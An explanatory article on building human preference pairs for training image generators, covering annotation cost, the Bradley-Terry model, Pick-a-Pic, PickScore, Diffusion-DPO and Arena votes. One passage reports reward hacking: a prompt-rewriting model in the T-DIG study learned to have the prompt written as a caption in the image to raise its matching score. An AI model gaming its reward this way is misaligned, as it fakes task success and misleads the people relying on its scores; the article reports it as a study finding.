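# Human-in-the-loop construction of preference pairs for training image generators, and the trade-off between cost and quality

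## What a preference pair is and what it costs

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on a huge collection of captioned images. It can then draw almost anything, but often badly. For example, it may draw five coins when the prompt asked for four, or produce a dull composition. To correct this, developers collect preference pairs. Each pair consists of two images made from the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Developers then train the generator further to produce more pictures like the preferred ones and fewer like the rejected ones. People usually do the marking, which is slow and expensive, so researchers often study how much human judgment a good generator needs and where to use it.

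### From a prompt to a pair

*Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2024) used the prompt "four coins" to study counting errors. Suppose a generator makes four candidate images for this prompt. Image A shows four coins on a table, B shows five, C shows four but one has melted into its neighbour, and D shows three. A person who looks at A and B and picks A has cast one vote. The record of that vote is the tuple ("four coins", A, B), which lists the prompt, the preferred image and the rejected image. Papers also call the two images "chosen" and "rejected" or, as in *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), "winner" and "loser".

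Four candidate images form six pairs. An annotator who ranks all four images orders every pair, while one who picks only the best and worst orders five, leaving out the pair of middle images. Either way, the resulting data doesn't record why the annotator preferred an image. If the annotator preferred A to B because A shows the right number of objects, but A also has warmer light, training on this pair will push the generator towards warm light as well as correct counting. Only a large number of pairs in which light and counting vary independently can separate the two effects.

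The four images differ because of how the generator works. Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. As *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) explains, such a model rests on two processes. The forward process takes a real image and adds a little random noise, over and over, until no trace of the image remains. Each step computes

new image = √(1 − β) × old image + √β × noise

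where β is a small number that sets how much noise the step adds. A neural network then learns the reverse process, which removes the noise a little at a time. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, with the prompt as an extra input that steers each step. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe this as refinement from coarse to fine: the rough structure appears early and the detail late.

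The starting noise comes from a random number generator, and the seed is the number that initializes it. Repeating a prompt with the same model, settings and seed gives the same picture, and changing only the seed gives a new one. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) swapped one seed for another partway through generation and found that the starting noise largely controlled the content, while the random noise added at later steps had no visible effect.

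The seed can greatly affect whether an image has the right number of objects. With prompts asking for two of some object, Li and colleagues got 14 correct images out of 16 from one seed of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open generator, and 3 out of 16 from another, though they had picked those two seeds to show the contrast. In a larger test, with prompts asking for four objects and 480 images for each of five seeds, accuracy ranged from 28.3 to 41.0 percent. Although this accuracy is low, it makes the generator a good source of pairs. If one image in three is correct and the images are independent, about 79 percent of sets of four contain at least one correct and one incorrect image.

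Newer models can make it harder to collect pairs of clearly different images. Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Settle at the Mode!* that FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open generator, produces nearly redundant images for the prompt "a portrait photo of a woman". A person choosing between two such images may pick almost at random, and that vote costs as much as any other. Developers can get more variety by drawing candidates from several models or by rewording the prompt for each image.

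### Why people compare instead of scoring

Scoring each image from 1 to 5 can give more information than comparing two images, but people use rating scales differently. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) notes that a rating on a 100-point scale can take 100 values, while a comparison yields a single bit, and that anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher. But some people rate generously and others harshly, and the same person's ratings may drift over time. A comparison removes most of this variation because the same person judges both images at the same moment. In that paper's experiments, a single rating was often much noisier than a single comparison, and comparisons gave more accurate estimates once their noise was low enough.

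In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this by having fifteen specialists in Chinese painting both rate and compare 150 paintings, with a panel of five for each category. Individual specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10 to 81 percent. They agreed more when comparing. Kendall's W, a measure of how well several rankings match (1 means they are identical), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. All five specialists on a panel agreed on 42.4 percent of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but on 28.7 percent when the researchers converted their ratings into implied choices on the same pairs. The specialists always rated first, so familiarity with the paintings may explain some of the gap. Judging paintings without prompts is also not quite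 the same task as judging generated images.

Speed is a weaker argument for comparisons, although *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) lists it among the possible advantages. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing two paintings took about 8 to 14 seconds and rating one took 25 to 29, but only five people took part. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found shorter average times for comparisons, with eight people. The raters agreed on 95 percent of comparisons, but most pairs were easy to judge because they differed by about two points or more on a five-point scale. Zhao's experts, who judged harder material, took a median of 21 to 28 seconds per comparison and 12 to 46 per rating, so the ranges overlap.

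Comparisons can even take far more time in total. Zhao's experts spent 108 of their roughly 115 hours on comparisons, because fifty paintings make 1,225 possible pairs and the team used half of them. Training pairs mostly avoid this problem, since nobody needs to rank every image against every other.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A pile of votes becomes useful for training once it yields a score for each image. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each image a score and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between the two scores, the margin. If A has score a and B has score b, then

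P(A beats B) = σ(a − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Let A, the image with four clean coins, have a score of 1.5, and let B, the one with five, have 0.5. The margin is 1, so the model predicts that A wins about 73 percent of votes. A margin of 2 would give 88 percent, a margin of 0.2 only 55 percent, and equal scores 50 percent. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so the scores have no meaning except relative to one another.

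In practice, the calculation goes from votes to scores. If 73 of 100 people pick A, the best estimate of the margin is ln(73/27), or about 1. With many images and only a few votes on each pair, a computer adjusts all the scores together to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. A vote for B also pushes the scores about 2.7 times as hard, because the model gave it a lower probability. A careless mistake on an easy pair therefore distorts the scores more than the same mistake on a close pair.

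Ties need extra treatment. Zhao and colleagues used an extension of the model that adds a third outcome, which is most likely when the scores are close. Others count a tie as half a win for each side.

The model assumes that all images can be ranked on a single scale that is the same for everybody. This seems to hold well enough for a single careful judge, since Zhao's experts contradicted themselves (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in at most 4.47 percent of triples. The assumption fits a crowd less well. If half the voters love moody lighting and half hate it, the model gives equal scores to two images that differ only in lighting, just as it would if no voter had a preference.

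### Agreement, and judges that are not people

Agreement, or how often two judges pick the same image of a pair, is the usual measure of label reliability, but it reflects several factors, including each judge's consistency and how evenly the pair splits opinion. When Zhao's team showed experts the same pair twice, they repeated their answer between 78.3 and 93.3 percent of the time, so even perfect instructions would not bring agreement between different people to 100 percent. Two independent voters facing the coins above, each with a 73 percent chance of picking A, will agree only about 61 percent of the time even if both pay full attention.

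Whether the judge wrote the prompt also matters. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) compared the choices of users who had written their own prompts with those of outsiders, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers. The outsiders scored 68.0 percent at predicting the users' choices. Random guessing scored 56.8 percent, because the scoring gave partial credit for ties. Even a careful outsider cannot fully make up for not knowing what the user had in mind.

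A machine label is a preference that comes from a reward model or a vision-language model (VLM) instead of a person. A reward model is trained on preference pairs, typically with the Bradley-Terry loss, to give any image a score that predicts human preference. The one that Kirstain and colleagues trained scored 70.5 percent on the same test, slightly above the human outsiders. A VLM reads images and text together, so a developer can use it to choose which of two images fits the prompt better. Li and colleagues used one for the narrower job of answering questions like "How many apples are in the image?", and ran it over 30,000 generated images to find the reliable seeds. A machine label takes little computing time, but its errors tend to repeat. A model biased toward glossy skin will favor it every time, so its errors don't cancel out over many pairs as a person's slips partly do.

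### Two routes from pairs to a better generator

A developer can train the generator directly on a set of pairs, without a separate reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), and its version for image generators is Diffusion-DPO. The method raises the probability of the preferred image and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the generator from before this training. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the general form, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with each image's score replaced by a constant times the change in its log-probability from the reference model.

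The alternative is to train a reward model on the pairs and then optimize the generator against it. In one common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the generator makes a group of images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. A penalty keeps the generator close to the reference model. This gets more out of each human vote, because the reward model can score any number of new images. But training can also exploit any flaw in the reward model. For example, *T-DIG* (2026) trained a model to rewrite prompts so that the images would vary more. When the reward was for matching the prompt, the rewriting model began to have the prompt written as a caption inside the image, which raised the matching score but made the images worse on a measure of human preference.

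Wu and colleagues read ten technical reports on leading image generators from April 2025 to April 2026 and found that the field had settled on combining DPO and GRPO, although the number of GRPO variants keeps growing.

### What a pair costs

The bill has three parts:

total cost = (images × cost per image) + (pairs × votes per pair × price per vote) + cost of training and checking the annotators

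Generating the images is usually a small part of the cost of a preference pair. In the *T-DIG* experiments, two recent open generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, took 5 to 11 seconds to render four images, and rewriting the prompts for more variety added 6 to 12 percent to that time.

*Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (Arabzadeh, Diaz and He, 2024) reports that annotators took an average of 106 seconds per judgment, at a cost of about $0.50 each. The task was bigger than judging a normal preference pair because each judgment compared two sets of eight images on a five-point scale. Three people judged each comparison, and the 13,500 judgments come to roughly 400 hours and $6,750.

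That works out to about $17 an hour. At that rate, a 25-second comparison of two single images, about the speed of Zhao's experts, would cost about $0.12. This estimate is rough, since specialists charge more and crowd workers may click faster, but it is good enough for a sample budget. Suppose a team wants 10,000 pairs from 10,000 prompts, with four candidate images per prompt and three votes per pair. Rendering the images takes 14 to 31 hours at the speeds above. Voting takes about 208 hours of human time and costs $3,600, or $15,000 if each vote costs as much as a set comparison.

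The third part, quality control, is easy to forget. It takes paid time and adds no new training pairs. Zhao's experts had to read a scoring guide, wait at least ten seconds before answering, and each judge 30 repeated pairs as a consistency check. Arabzadeh and colleagues ran 100 tests in which one of the two sets belonged to a different prompt, and the annotators' consensus was right every time.

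Every project that builds preference pairs has to decide whose images to use, who judges them and how many votes to collect per pair, and each choice affects the cost differently. Samples from the generator in training show its current mistakes, but they go out of date as it improves. Pairs from other models are often free to download, but they may show mistakes that this generator never makes. The judge can be the person who wrote the prompt, a paid annotator, an expert or a machine. Judging is the largest item in the budget, and its cost rises in proportion to the number of votes per pair. Extra votes help most on close pairs, but nobody knows for certain which pairs are close until some votes are in.

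The last decision is which pairs to discard. Three votes at $0.12 each cost $0.36 per pair, so a team that discards a third of its pairs after voting pays $0.54 in votes for each pair it keeps. An automatic screen that removes hopeless or near-identical candidates before anyone looks at them wastes only rendering time, but it can also remove good pairs without anyone seeing them.

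## Users' clicks as training data: Pick-a-Pic and Diffusion-DPO

Until 2023, companies held most of the large records of which generated images people prefer, and the public had no access to them. That year Kirstain and colleagues, at Tel Aviv University and the image-generation company Stability AI, built a web app where anyone could generate images and choose between them. They released the choices as a public dataset called Pick-a-Pic. In *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023) then used the dataset to retrain two open generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. Many later training methods are variants of their method, Diffusion-DPO.

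### How the app recorded a choice

A user typed a prompt, and the app showed two images made from it. The user clicked the better one, or marked a tie if neither was clearly better. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and showed the new pair, repeating this until the user changed the prompt. Each answer added a record to the dataset containing the prompt, the two images and the label. Kirstain and colleagues don't say which image the app replaced after a tie.

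Voting also helped users find an image they liked. The preferred image stayed on screen, and each vote brought a new one to compare it with. This gave users a reason to vote honestly, since clicking the wrong image would discard the one they liked.

The team settled on two images with a tie option after also trying four images without ties and two images without ties. The chosen layout did better than both alternatives on user engagement and agreement between raters. It yields less data per click than the four-image layout, because picking the best of four images gives three preference pairs, compared with one from a choice between two.

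Keeping the winner on screen also probably gives the dataset much more variety among its rejected images than among its preferred ones. Suppose a user with perfectly consistent taste casts 16 votes on one prompt, about the average for the dataset's second version, and so sees 17 images. After a few rounds the image on screen is the best of many, so a new image rarely beats it. On average, only about three of the 17 images ever win a vote, and the other 14 appear only as rejected images. Real users are less consistent, so more of their images win at least once.

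The app drew its images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a retrained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and early variants of SDXL. It also varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, so many votes compare two models or two settings as well as two pictures. Users usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal to Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a guidance scale of 9 to one of 3. Kirstain and colleagues note that higher scales tend to give more vivid images. A generator trained on these pairs will learn to make its images somewhat more vivid, whatever the prompt asks for.

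### Who voted, and what the researchers filtered out

The team advertised the app on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit and paid nobody for votes. The users came because they wanted pictures, and Kirstain and colleagues saw this as the main strength of the data. The users' prompts, such as "Portrait of a giant, fluffy, ninja teddy bear", also differ from the photo captions researchers had often used for testing.

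The main costs were computing and storage, some of which Stability AI and a Google research program donated. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, put the cost of the second version at $47,950, but that figure is an estimate of what the same number of votes would cost at five cents each.

To limit abuse of the publicly available app, the team required every user to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. Users also had to agree to the release of their data. The team banned people who generated sexual or otherwise unsafe images, ran several copies of the app at once, or voted implausibly fast. The app also blocked some prompts using a list of forbidden phrases. Each user could make at most 1,000 interactions, though the team raised this limit from time to time. Before releasing the data, the team removed the records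 of banned users and any remaining prompts with forbidden phrases.

These filters can catch bots and people who click at random to get more pictures, but not someone who votes at a normal speed and picks the wrong image. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have judged carelessly and that some unsafe images remain in the data.

### Two versions and several counts

Papers give different sizes for Pick-a-Pic, partly because they count different things and partly because the dataset kept growing. *FestDPO* (2026), which trains fast generators on the second version, gives the lowest recent count.

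| What the count covers | Votes or pairs | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the app had gathered when the paper appeared | 968,965 | 66,798 | Kirstain and colleagues |
| Version 1, the training set for the paper's experiments | 583,747 | 37,523 | Kirstain and colleagues |
| Version 2, all preferences | 959,000 | about 58,000 | Karthik and colleagues |
| Version 2, pairs | 851,293 | 58,960 | *FestDPO* |

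The two counts for version 2 differ by about 108,000, or 11 percent, probably because of ties. Diffusion-DPO needs one preferred and one rejected image, so researchers drop ties when they prepare the data for it. The prompt counts agree once rounded.

Karthik and colleagues also count 1,025,015 images in version 2, which is close to what the app's design would produce. A user who casts 16 votes on a prompt sees 17 images, so each prompt should have one more image than votes. Adding 58,000 prompts to 959,000 votes gives an expected total of 1,017,000 images.

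For testing, Kirstain and colleagues set aside 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, and took one pair for each prompt. No test prompt appears in the training set. Otherwise, a model could score well by remembering which image won earlier rounds of the same session.

### PickScore

PickScore is the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on the votes. They started from CLIP-H, a network that had already learned to match images with captions. It turns the prompt into one list of numbers and the image into another, and the score measures how well the two lists line up:

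score = (prompt vector · image vector) × T

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and T is a scaling factor the model learns. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each pair of scores into a predicted choice, and adjusts the network so that the images users picked get higher scores.

PickScore can also learn from ties. The training target is 100 percent for the chosen image in a normal vote and 50 percent for each image in a tie. If two images score 21.5 and 21.0, the model predicts that the first wins 62 percent of the time. The loss is 0.47 if the user picked the first image, 0.97 if the user picked the second, and 0.03 for a tie. Each vote counts for less when its prompt has many votes, so that a few long sessions don't dominate.

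Training PickScore took less than an hour on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. It ran for 4,000 steps of 128 pairs each, or 512,000 pairs in total, which is less than one full pass through the data. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5 percent accuracy, compared with 60.8 percent for the original CLIP-H. Two other reward models of the time, HPS and ImageReward, scored 66.7 and 61.1 percent, but PickScore had an advantage because its training data came from the same app as the test data.

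A reward model can improve results without any change to the generator. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the noise and adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt, and let PickScore choose one. Human judges preferred its choice to an ordinary image from the unaltered prompt 71.4 percent of the time, and to CLIP-H's choice 71.3 percent of the time. PickScore sometimes chose a prettier image that followed the prompt less closely. Rendering 100 images to show one also takes a lot of computation, which the user has to repeat for every new prompt. Retraining the generator moves that extra computation to a single training run.

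### From DPO to a loss for image generators

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed DPO for language models. They began with the usual goal of training against a reward model:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(model, reference model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the penalty for that movement. A small β lets training push rewards higher but makes the outputs less varied, while a large β keeps the model close to the reference model and limits its improvement.

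This goal has an exact solution. For a prompt c, the best possible model produces image x with probability

p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) × exp(r(c, x) / β) / Z(c)

where r is the reward, p_ref is the reference model's probability, and Z(c) is a constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. For example, let β be 1 and let image A have a reward one point higher than image B. If the reference model was equally likely to produce either, the best model produces A about 2.7 times as often as B.

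Z(c) is a sum over every possible image, so nobody can compute it. Fortunately, it disappears. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(c, x) = β × log( p*(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ) + β × log Z(c)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(c) is the same for two images with the same prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

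loss = −log σ( β × log[ p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred) ] − β × log[ p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected) ] )

Every term in this formula comes from either the model in training or the reference model.

A language model can use this loss directly, because it computes the probability of each word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the text. A diffusion model doesn't directly compute the probability of an image, which is a sum over the many series of denoising steps that could produce it. Lai and colleagues explain that a typical model takes 100 to 1,000 steps, and that computing the probability exactly, or training through the whole series, is too slow and unstable to be practical.

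Wallace, Dang and colleagues replaced the probability with something easy to measure. The argument has four steps:

1. Consider the whole path from pure noise to finished image instead of the image alone. The probability of a path is a product of the probabilities of its steps, and the model provides a formula for each step.
2. The loss should contain an average over all paths that end in the given image. Because −log σ is convex (its graph curves upward), the average of the losses for single paths is never smaller than the loss for the average path. Training can therefore minimize the average of the losses, which is an upper bound.
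3. Instead of adding up all T steps of a path, training picks one at random and multiplies its contribution by T. The same argument shows that this also gives an upper bound.
4. It is hard to find the paths by which the model might have reached an image that already exists. Training instead adds random noise to the finished image, as in the model's original training. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024), which uses the same loss to remove unwanted content from generators, marks this step as an approximation, so the final loss is not strictly an upper bound.

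What remains of each step is a comparison of denoising errors. The software adds known noise to an image, and the network tries to predict that noise. The error E is the squared difference between the prediction and the actual noise. The loss becomes

margin = −B × [ (E(preferred) − E_ref(preferred)) − (E(rejected) − E_ref(rejected)) ]

loss = −log σ(margin)

where B, the effective β, combines β, the number of steps T and a weight for the noise level. The margin grows when the network gets better at removing noise from the preferred image, or worse at removing it from the rejected one. A network that is good at recovering a certain sort of picture from noise will also tend to turn fresh noise into pictures of that sort, which is why this changes what the generator draws.

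Some images are easier to denoise than others. A plain blue sky gives a low error whether or not anyone likes it. Diffusion-DPO therefore subtracts the reference model's error on the same noisy image, which leaves only the change due to training.

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) restates the loss as a classification problem. The network predicts which of two images the user picked, and its denoising errors determine the prediction. Each training step needs four errors, one for each image from each of the network's two copies. The generator doesn't have to make new images during training, so a team can reuse a fixed set of pairs like Pick-a-Pic as often as it likes.

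### A worked example

Take the prompt "four coins" again, with A (four coins) as the preferred image and B (five coins) as the rejected one. At some noise level, the reference model has an error of 0.1000 on both. After some training, the model's error is 0.0999 on A and 0.1002 on B. With an effective β of 2,000,

margin = −2,000 × [ (0.0999 − 0.1000) − (0.1002 − 0.1000) ] = −2,000 × (−0.0003) = 0.6

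The model now gives the user's choice a probability of σ(0.6), or about 65 percent, and the loss is 0.437. At the start of training the two copies of the network were identical, so the margin was 0, the probability was 50 percent and the loss was 0.693. The errors have changed by only 0.1 and 0.2 percent, so the effective β has to be large for these changes to affect the loss noticeably.

Two thirds of this margin comes from the model getting worse at denoising B. The model doesn't have to improve on A. If its error had risen to 0.1001 on A and 0.1004 on B, the margin would still be 0.6 and the loss 0.437. The loss falls as the error on B grows relative to the error on A, so a generator can lower the loss while getting worse at denoising both images.

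Suppose the user clicked on B by mistake. The images and the errors are the same, but the margin is −0.6 and the loss is 1.037. As with the scores of a reward model, the unexpected vote pushes harder than the expected one would. Rafailov and colleagues derived the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each training step changes the network. The gradient weights each pair by σ(−margin), the probability that the model gives to the choice the user didn't make. This weight is 0.354 for the correct label and 0.646 for the wrong one. A mislabeled pair therefore pushes the model in the wrong direction 1.8 times as hard as a correctly labeled one pushes it in the right direction.

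The imbalance gets worse as the model improves. At a margin of 2, a correct label has a weight of 0.119 and a wrong one 0.881, more than seven times as much. The weights make training concentrate on pairs that the model still gets wrong, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could break down without the weights. But the weighting treats a pair with a bad label the same as a pair that the model has yet to learn.

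### How much damage wrong labels do

The same numbers give a rough idea of the effect on a whole dataset. Imagine many pairs like the one above, with a share p of the labels flipped. At a margin of 0.6, the average push in the right direction is

(1 − p) × 0.354 − p × 0.646 = 0.354 − p

With no flipped labels, the push is 0.354. It falls to 0.254 with 10 percent of labels flipped and to 0.154 with 20 percent, less than half the original value. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) gives the same expression as the gradient weight for a variant of DPO that allows for a known share of wrong labels.

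The push also reaches zero sooner, at a margin of ln((1 − p)/p), which is 2.2 when 10 percent of the labels are wrong and 1.4 when 20 percent are. At that margin, the wrong labels pull back as hard as the correct ones push forward. This calculation treats all pairs as alike and doesn't account for a large network's ability to memorize individual wrong pairs.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, tested this by flipping random labels in Pick-a-Pic version 2 before running Diffusion-DPO. They measured the results with several reward models, including ImageReward, where higher is better:

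| Labels flipped | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| 10 percent | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 20 percent | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 30 percent | −0.05 | 0.66 |

By their estimate, flipping 20 percent of the labels erased about half of what Stable Diffusion 1.5 had gained from the training. Other measures were less sensitive. SDXL's PickScore was almost the same with 10 percent flipped (22.53) as with none (22.52), though it fell to 22.38 with 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues point out that random flips may also do different damage from real mistakes, because real mistakes are not spread evenly over the pairs. The "none" row still includes the users' own mistakes.

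*DenseDPO* (2025), which collects preferences on short segments of generated videos, found similar evidence. Training on half of the labels gave clearly better results than training on all of them with 40 percent flipped. This is consistent with the arithmetic for the start of training, when every pair has a weight of 0.5. Flipping 40 percent of the labels then reduces the average push to a fifth of its original size, while removing half of the pairs doesn't weaken it. But a 40 percent error rate is extreme, and *DenseDPO* also got its best results from doubling the number of labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a small, clean set is always the better way to spend a labeling budget.

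Some researchers try to limit the damage during training. Zhang and colleagues compare the model's predictions at several points in the run and give a pair less weight if its label keeps contradicting them or if they keep changing. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, go further and treat each pair as correct, flipped or tied, depending on the margin. In their comparisons, the corrected models won 60.5 percent of the time against ordinary DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5 percent. Both methods save the cost of new votes, but they rely on the model to judge its own training data. If most users share a bias, the labels of users who don't share it will look wrong.

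### What the retrained generators gained

*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after Diffusion-DPO on PartiPrompts, a standard set of test prompts:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.31 | 21.71 |
| HPSv2 (a reward model) | 26.96 | 27.46 |
| ImageReward (a reward model) | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| CLIP (match with the prompt) | 32.70 | 33.57 |
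| Aesthetic score (ignores the prompt) | 5.28 | 5.38 |

All five scores rose by more than their margins of error, but the gains are moderate. If these PickScore values are on the model's original scale, a difference of 0.40 corresponds to a predicted chance of about 60 percent that a user would choose the new image. PickScore is also the least independent of the five measures, because it was trained on data from the same app's users as the generator. The rise in the CLIP score is more reassuring, since CLIP was not trained on preference votes.

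Diffusion-DPO also improved SDXL. Karthik and colleagues tested the model on DPG-Bench, a set of long prompts that average 67 words. A separate model answers questions about each image, and the score is the percentage of details it marks as correct. SDXL's score rose from 74.65 to 76.74 after Diffusion-DPO. Its VQAScore, another measure of how well images match their prompts, rose from 84.33 to 85.67, and its score for visual quality rose from 0.72 to 0.74.

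The same researchers also ran DPO with random labels, apparently on images from newer generators. SDXL's score on DPG-Bench still rose to 75.66, almost half of the gain from Pick-a-Pic's human votes, and visual quality rose to 0.74, the same as with those votes. Only VQAScore differed clearly between the two, at 84.42 for random labels. Random labels should teach the model no preference, because their effects should cancel out. A gain of one or two points on one automatic measure is therefore weak evidence that a generator has learned what people like. Part of such a gain may come from further training on new images, or from chance.

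Diffusion-DPO compares more favorably with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the generator learns to imitate a set of images. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) found that fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 a lot but made SDXL worse, probably because SDXL could already make better images than those in the dataset. Diffusion-DPO improved both models. It learns from the difference between two images, so it can use a mediocre pair as long as one image is better than the other.

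The votes were free, but Karthik and colleagues list the training of Diffusion-DPO at 30 A100 GPU-days, equivalent to running one A100 chip for 30 days. Training PickScore on the earlier version of the votes took less than a third of one GPU-day, though a reward model doesn't improve the generator until somebody uses it for selection or further training. Wallace, Dang and colleagues also tried replacing the users with machine labels, in what Karthik and colleagues describe as a preliminary exploration.

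### Why the dataset aged

Pick-a-Pic's pairs reflect the mistakes generators made in 2023. Its images are 512 by 512 pixels, while generators had moved to 1,024 by 1,024 by 2024. A newer generator learns little from votes against distorted faces or blurred backgrounds because it rarely makes those mistakes. It also can't learn from these pairs about details too small to see at the lower resolution. The prompts remain more useful than the images, and Karthik and colleagues reused them to make new pairs with newer generators.

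Another weakness, present from the start, is that each comparison has only one vote. Zhang and colleagues give two examples. For a prompt about the Titanic sinking into a glass of water, the user chose the image that is plainly worse in both quality and match with the prompt, which looks like a mistake. For "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration", Zhang and colleagues showed the two images to 25 people. Eighteen preferred the image that the user had rejected, and seven agreed with the user. The two records look the same in the dataset, and Diffusion-DPO treats them as equally certain.

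Other datasets distribute their votes differently. According to *FestDPO*, HPSv2 has about 798,000 choices for 434,000 pairs, or nearly two per pair. That is enough to reveal some disagreements but not to settle them.

Extra votes would be harder to interpret for Pick-a-Pic, because they would come from outsiders who didn't write the prompt. If three outsiders disagree with the user about the Titanic, the user probably made a mistake, but with the girl who used to be a cat, the user may have had something else in mind. The dataset keeps an anonymous ID for every user, so researchers can study one person's votes together. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) did this for the 631 most active users, holding back 50 pairs from each to test whether a model could predict that person's choices. This can distinguish unusual taste from carelessness, but only for people who voted often.

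## Five million votes and a reward model: Arena

Any fixed set of preference pairs becomes outdated as new generators make new mistakes. A website that keeps collecting votes can avoid this. Arena is a public site where visitors compare the output of AI models, and the company behind it, Arena Intelligence, uses their votes to rank the models. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes, more than eight times as many as were used to train PickScore. Visitors cast the votes between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from over 100 generators. The team, from Arena Intelligence and the University of California, Los Angeles, then used the reward model to improve two open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4.

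### How visitors vote

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees two images from two unnamed models. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site reveals the names after the visitor picks an image. It draws two new models after every vote, according to Arena's *FAQ*. In Pick-a-Pic's app, the preferred image stayed on screen, so a few strong images won most of the votes. Because Arena replaces both models, its preferred images should be about as varied as its rejected ones.

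The data that Arena shares with researchers include the prompt text, the outcome of the vote and the names of the two models. Only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, but hiding the names may not be enough to keep the models anonymous. *When Anonymity Breaks* found that the images from each generator form distinctive clusters, which made it possible to tell 22 generators apart by computer with high accuracy. A practised voter might learn to do the same by eye.

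Some generators get more votes than others. The *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) of Arena, then called LMArena, gives a new model five times the normal chance of appearing until it has 3,000 votes, and a top-ten model three times. If the image rankings followed the same rules, most of the votes are about new or strong generators, which is useful to anyone training another one.

According to the same policy, the site guards against bad votes by checking every vote for bots, limiting the number of votes per IP address per day and thinning out prompts that turn up too often. Ban and colleagues also removed careless voters before training, but they don't report how they identified these voters or how many votes they dropped.

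Bad prompts are easier to find than bad voters, and Arena uses a language model to filter them out. The filter removed about 15 percent of prompts, including requests for a résumé or a video and one that read only "Random sfw". Votes on such prompts are close to random, so they narrow the gap between the scores of good and bad generators. After filtering, strong generators rose in the ranking and weak ones fell.

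To train the generators, Ban and colleagues used a stricter filter that also rejected prompts that were very short, in other languages or about obscure names, which left 10,000 prompts. A generator trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts did 3.6 percentage points worse in their main test.

### From votes to a score

The reward model starts from Qwen3.6-27B, an open VLM with 27 billion parameters. A VLM normally produces text, so the team added a single layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the input into one number, the score. They trained the model with the Bradley-Terry loss, which was also used for PickScore.

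The team slightly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of every training image at random and added faint noise. This makes it harder for the network to learn to score images higher just because they are brighter. Training made one pass through the votes in batches of about 1,000 pairs, which took roughly 5,000 steps.

The two images in a vote usually come from different generators, so the votes contain a lot of information about how generators differ. But the reward model later has to rank images that a single generator made from the same prompt, and these may differ much less than the images people voted on.

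### Training on new images

Diffusion-DPO trains on images that already exist. In online reinforcement learning, the generator makes new images throughout training and the reward model scores them. Ban and colleagues used a method called DiffusionNFT. In each round, the generator makes 24 images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 in total. Every image gets a score, and the software compares it with the average for the same prompt:

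advantage = (score − average for the prompt) / standard deviation of the batch

weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × (advantage / 5), kept between 0 and 1

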